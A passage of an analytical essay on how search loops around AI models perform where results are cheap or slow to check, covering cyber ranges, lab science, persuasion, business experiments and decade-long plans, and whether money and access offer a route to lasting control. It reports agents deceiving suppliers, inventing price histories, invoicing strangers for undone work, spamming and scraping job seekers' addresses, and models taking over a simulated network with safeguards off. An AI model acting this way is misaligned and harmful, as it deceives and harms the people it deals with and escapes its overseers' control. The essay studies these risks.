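| Breaking into a simulated network | Minutes to days | As many as the budget allows | Ends with a reset |
| Laboratory science | Hours to years | A handful to thousands | Uses up materials, or may harm a patient |
| Persuasion | Seconds for a click, months for a lasting belief | Many with a large audience, few with one person | May make the next try harder |
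| Business strategy | Days to years | Many for tiny firms, few for a large one | Loses money and reputation |
| Plans that take years | Years | Usually one | Is often permanent |

### Software and simulated networks

Software with good tests has the largest generator-verifier gap outside mathematics. A loop can try millions of changes on a copy of the software, where mistakes do no damage. With repeated sampling, one agent passed the tests on more than three times as many real software issues as it did with a single attempt. The gap is smaller once the software is in use. An update that deletes customers' records can pass every test its developers thought of, and restoring the old version won't bring the records back.

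Computer networks are a more worrying case, because access to other people's machines helps with many harmful goals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent tries to take over. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. According to AISI, the attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps on average and finished the range in three of ten attempts. At that success rate, if attempts were independent, a loop that made five of them would succeed about 83% of the time.

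The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
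|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A model with a true success rate close to 100% would usually succeed in all twelve runs, but even a model with a 78% success rate would do so about one time in twenty.

The three models differed, but they faced the same network and the same test of success, so the gap between checking and producing was just as wide for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, as for the other two. You can't tell from the size of the gap when a model will become good enough to use the opportunity that an easy check creates.

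The test also left out some of the conditions that make real attacks difficult. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders is especially important for a loop because it makes h zero in the formula above, so a failed step only wastes time. A real company that notices one intrusion in twenty can shut out an attacker who would have succeeded on the hundredth try. Because the network was undefended, the test can't show how often defenders would notice these models.

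### Laboratory science

The generator-verifier gap varies widely across laboratory science. A chemist looking for a molecule that blocks an enzyme can test hundreds of candidates on one plate and get the results the same day. This task comes close to having Wei's five properties, and a loop that proposes molecules could use the measurements much as a coding agent uses test results. A researcher who wants a drug that extends life has to wait decades for results, and side effects may appear only after many people have taken it.

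The usual workaround is to select on an early measurement, such as whether the molecule blocks the enzyme, and hope that it predicts the later outcome. Each stage then has its own generator-verifier gap. The loop can test many molecules in a dish, but only a few candidates can go on to human trials. If blocking the enzyme doesn't help patients, a better search at the first stage will find stronger blockers that are no better as treatments.

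There is less direct evidence here than for software. AlphaEvolve's improvements in detecting DNA variants and simulating molecules came from programs that a computer could score without an experiment. These results show that a loop can improve a scientist's tools, but not how well it could choose among hypotheses that take a year to test.

In Latent Space's interview, Brown applies the same reasoning to AI research. If a model thinks for three weeks before it answers, evaluating it takes at least three weeks. Researchers can run some experiments in parallel, but they need the results of others before they can choose the next ones. He considers this wait for results the strongest argument for expecting slower progress.

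### Persuasion

Persuasion can be easy to measure when the goal is a small, immediate action. An advertiser knows within seconds whether someone clicked, and a program can show thousands of people different messages and keep the one that gets the most clicks.

The measurements are noisy, however, so detecting a small improvement takes many more visitors than detecting a large one. If one version of a sales page leads 1.7% of visitors to buy and another leads 4% to buy, a standard test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 800 visitors per version. Distinguishing 1.7% from 1.9% takes about 70,000 per version.

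The first two rates come from Andon Labs' experiment *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models each started five online businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of its ad clicks into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical campaign run by people. Its 11 sales imply about 650 clicks across all five businesses. Even if the model had tested several pages, it could not have learned much about which worked better from so few clicks.

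Failed attempts at persuasion can also reduce the number of people left to persuade. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum, and one user posted a public complaint. Qwen 3.8 sent so many messages that its email providers blocked them. The agents had three days and little money, so the results are poor evidence of how persuasive the models could be in a conversation. But they show that h is well above zero when people can report or block a sender.

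The generator-verifier gap is smallest when the goal is to change one particular person's mind about something important. A loop built to influence a head of state can't try a thousand arguments on them and keep the one that worked. It could test arguments on a simulation of the person, but it would then select the ones that persuade the simulation, which may not persuade the person.

### Running a business

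Easy measurement is not enough for a loop to master a goal. Profit is a single number that a bank reports automatically, yet business is not one of the first things loops have mastered. Models already do well in a simulated business. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine for one year, starting with $500, and scores it only on its final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra ended with an average of about $15,500.

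Results with real money have been much worse. In the Million-Bench experiment, 15 businesses each started with $1,000 and ran for 77 hours. All of them lost money. Faisal reports a total of 12 sales, $826 in revenue and $2,742 in losses, not counting the cost of running the models. In another experiment, Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible, and almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time.

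Besides being less realistic, the simulated vending machine already has a location and passing customers, while the real businesses had to find buyers from scratch. The simulated year also gives a model hundreds of days of sales to learn from. So the comparison shows that a good score in a simulator may not carry over to a real business, but not that the models lack business sense.

A short test can also reward inactivity. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing in the real-money experiment but still came first, with an average loss of $89. It spent little on advertising and turned away paying customers. Andon Labs described its strategy as "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable". A new business usually has to spend money before it earns any, so a loop that selected on three-day profit would favor businesses that barely operate.

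Longer tests are still hard to interpret. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café run by an AI agent. In about a month it took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. Some of that spending was clearly wasted, such as on 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. But Andon Labs, which also ran this experiment, hoped the losses came mostly from setup costs, and one month of accounts isn't enough to tell whether they did.

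None of these experiments tested what selection could add, because each business was a single attempt. The average loss in the Million-Bench experiment was about $183, and running the models in Bottleneck Labs' experiment cost about $400 per agent. At those prices, a thousand attempts would cost less than $600,000. If one tiny business in a thousand became worth several million dollars, a loop that launched them in bulk and kept the winners would make a profit. Start-up investors already work in a similar way. The main obstacles would be finding enough customers for a thousand businesses and keeping the advertising platforms and payment companies from closing the accounts.

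A large company choosing its strategy can't do this. It can't try the same merger a thousand times, and its competitors respond to what it does.

AlphaZero learned by practicing against copies of itself. In Latent Space's interview, Brown explains why this self-play works less well outside games like Go. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, self-play leads toward a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. That is what a player wants in chess and Go, but even in poker, the unbeatable strategy earns less from weak opponents than one that exploits their mistakes. With more players or shared interests, self-play loses this guarantee and can produce strange behavior. Business has many players, and most deals are supposed to benefit both sides, so the guarantee doesn't apply there.

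### Plans that take years

A plan that takes ten years usually gets one try, and by the time the result is known, the next plan faces a different world. The loop therefore has to choose a plan by its predicted outcome. How much this helps depends on ρ, the correlation between the predicted and the actual outcomes of the plans it considers. If both follow bell curves, the plan with the best forecast out of N is better than the average plan by at most

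ρ × √(2 ln N) standard deviations

Choosing the best of a million plans with a perfect forecast gives a gain of at most 5.3 standard deviations. If ρ is 0.1, the gain is at most 0.53, which is less than the 0.56 from choosing the better of just two plans with a perfect forecast.

Real forecasts may do worse than this formula suggests, because it assumes that forecasting errors are similar for every plan. A search through a million plans will find unusual ones, where a model of the world is least reliable. A plan may look excellent because the model leaves out whatever would make it fail.

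People carry out long plans by checking progress along the way. A space program, for example, can test an engine years before the launch. This works when each milestone has a reliable test and contributes to the final goal. Both conditions are doubtful for a plan to change a country's politics over twenty years, and I know of no experiment that could settle how well a loop would do.

### Are money and access a way around the limit?

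The case for a limit rests on goals such as reshaping a country's politics, where success comes slowly and is hard to recognize. But a loop might not need to recognize final success. Money, computing power and access to other systems help with almost any goal and are easy to count, so a loop could select for these first and leave the harder decisions until later.

The evidence so far is mixed, even for goals that are easy to measure, such as network access and profit. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network in every completed run, but all 15 businesses in the Million-Bench experiment lost money, including the five that GPT-6.2 Astra ran. One reason may be that software responds the same way each time, so an agent can keep experimenting until something works, whereas earning money requires the agreement of other people, who can refuse, complain or go elsewhere. The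 simulated network also had no defenders to object, as a real one normally would.

Easy measurements can be misleading too. Bottleneck Labs recorded $12,431 in invoices, most of which Qwen 3.8 sent to strangers for work it hadn't done. A loop that counted invoices would have scored this highly, while one that counted payments would have scored it zero. Even the right measure leaves things out. The bank balance in Vending-Bench measured money correctly but gave no weight to honesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived their suppliers while pursuing simulated profit. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

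So intermediate aims do weaken the limit. A loop that is good only at gaining access can cause great harm. Breaking into a hospital's network, for example, is dangerous even if the attacker has no sound long-term plan. The limit holds better for turning resources into lasting control. An attacker with money can pay for a political campaign without knowing which campaign will work. An attacker who needs to stay undetected for years also gets fewer tries, and loses more when one fails, than one who only needs to get in once.

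### Does success on research reports refute the limit?

Brown makes the best-known argument that AI can succeed where checking is hard, using the example of Deep Research, a product that writes research reports. He told Latent Space that people, even established researchers, often ask him whether reasoning models will ever work outside mathematics and programming, and that Deep Research shows they can.

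The interviewer suggested that reports might be a forgiving case, since there may be no clearly wrong answer and a mediocre report can look good. Brown thought readers could tell a good one from a mediocre one. He added that if people can't tell two outputs apart, it hardly matters whether the model is improving.

That is reasonable for a product meant to satisfy readers. It is less reassuring for plans, because two plans can look equally good on paper and have very different results. A person can read and rate a report in an hour, which is slower than running a test but much faster than waiting to see whether its advice works. Developers can collect thousands of these ratings. Brown's example therefore shows that the check needn't be mechanical or exact, but it doesn't cover goals where nobody can judge the result in time to learn from it.

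Tests of ordinary professional work suggest that models do fairly well on such tasks, but not as well as on tasks with automatic checks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models real tasks from their research organization, such as graphic design and planning a research project, and judged the models' work by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later tested six models, including those two, and found that none met the organization's standard for an employee.

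These results fit the idea that AI still improves at tasks that are hard to check, but more slowly. They don't prove it, because real work also requires a model to gather context and use several tools, and it may be harder than benchmark problems for that reason alone. Hong and colleagues also note that evaluating this kind of work takes more effort than running a standard benchmark, which is itself an obstacle to training on it.

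### What if the model is no longer a pure predictor?

The developer in Veedrac's story relied on the model being a text predictor that thinks for ten seconds at a time. Today's leading models don't fit that description. Labs train them with reinforcement learning, and GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for more than 15 hours to take over the Zero Energy network. Several of the developer's six reassurances no longer hold. A current agent can plan, keep notes and build on what it learned earlier in a task. A model can also acquire aims through training by reward, which the story ruled out, although that doesn't establish what aims any particular model has.

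The change also makes it harder to say what a loop contributes. Training with automatic checks moves some of the gains of search into the model, as distillation did for AlphaGo Zero. Brown describes one result. Engineers used to build elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. Reasoning models then did the same work from a single question, and the extra systems often made them worse. He expects much of today's scaffolding to become unnecessary too. A rule that restricted loops but ignored training would therefore miss a growing share of the capability.

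This loosens the claimed limit, because a goal may not need its own check if the skills it requires were checked in training. A model that learned to program and find errors on tasks with tests can use those skills in a plan that nobody can test. How much this helps depends on the goal. Designing a power grid consists largely of engineering problems with checkable answers, but few training tasks could grade judgments about how a rival government will react over the next ten years, because each outcome takes years to arrive and happens only once.

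Some researchers want to keep the predictor pure. Bengio and colleagues' Predictor, for example, only estimates how likely statements are to be true. The original argument about loops applies fully to such a system, but an honest and accurate forecaster is also the verifier that long plans lack. If it raised the correlation between forecasts and outcomes from 0.1 to 0.5, the most that a search through a million plans could gain would rise from 0.53 to 2.6 standard deviations. The accuracy that makes the Predictor useful as a guardrail would also make it more useful to someone who put it inside a loop to find the plan most likely to succeed.
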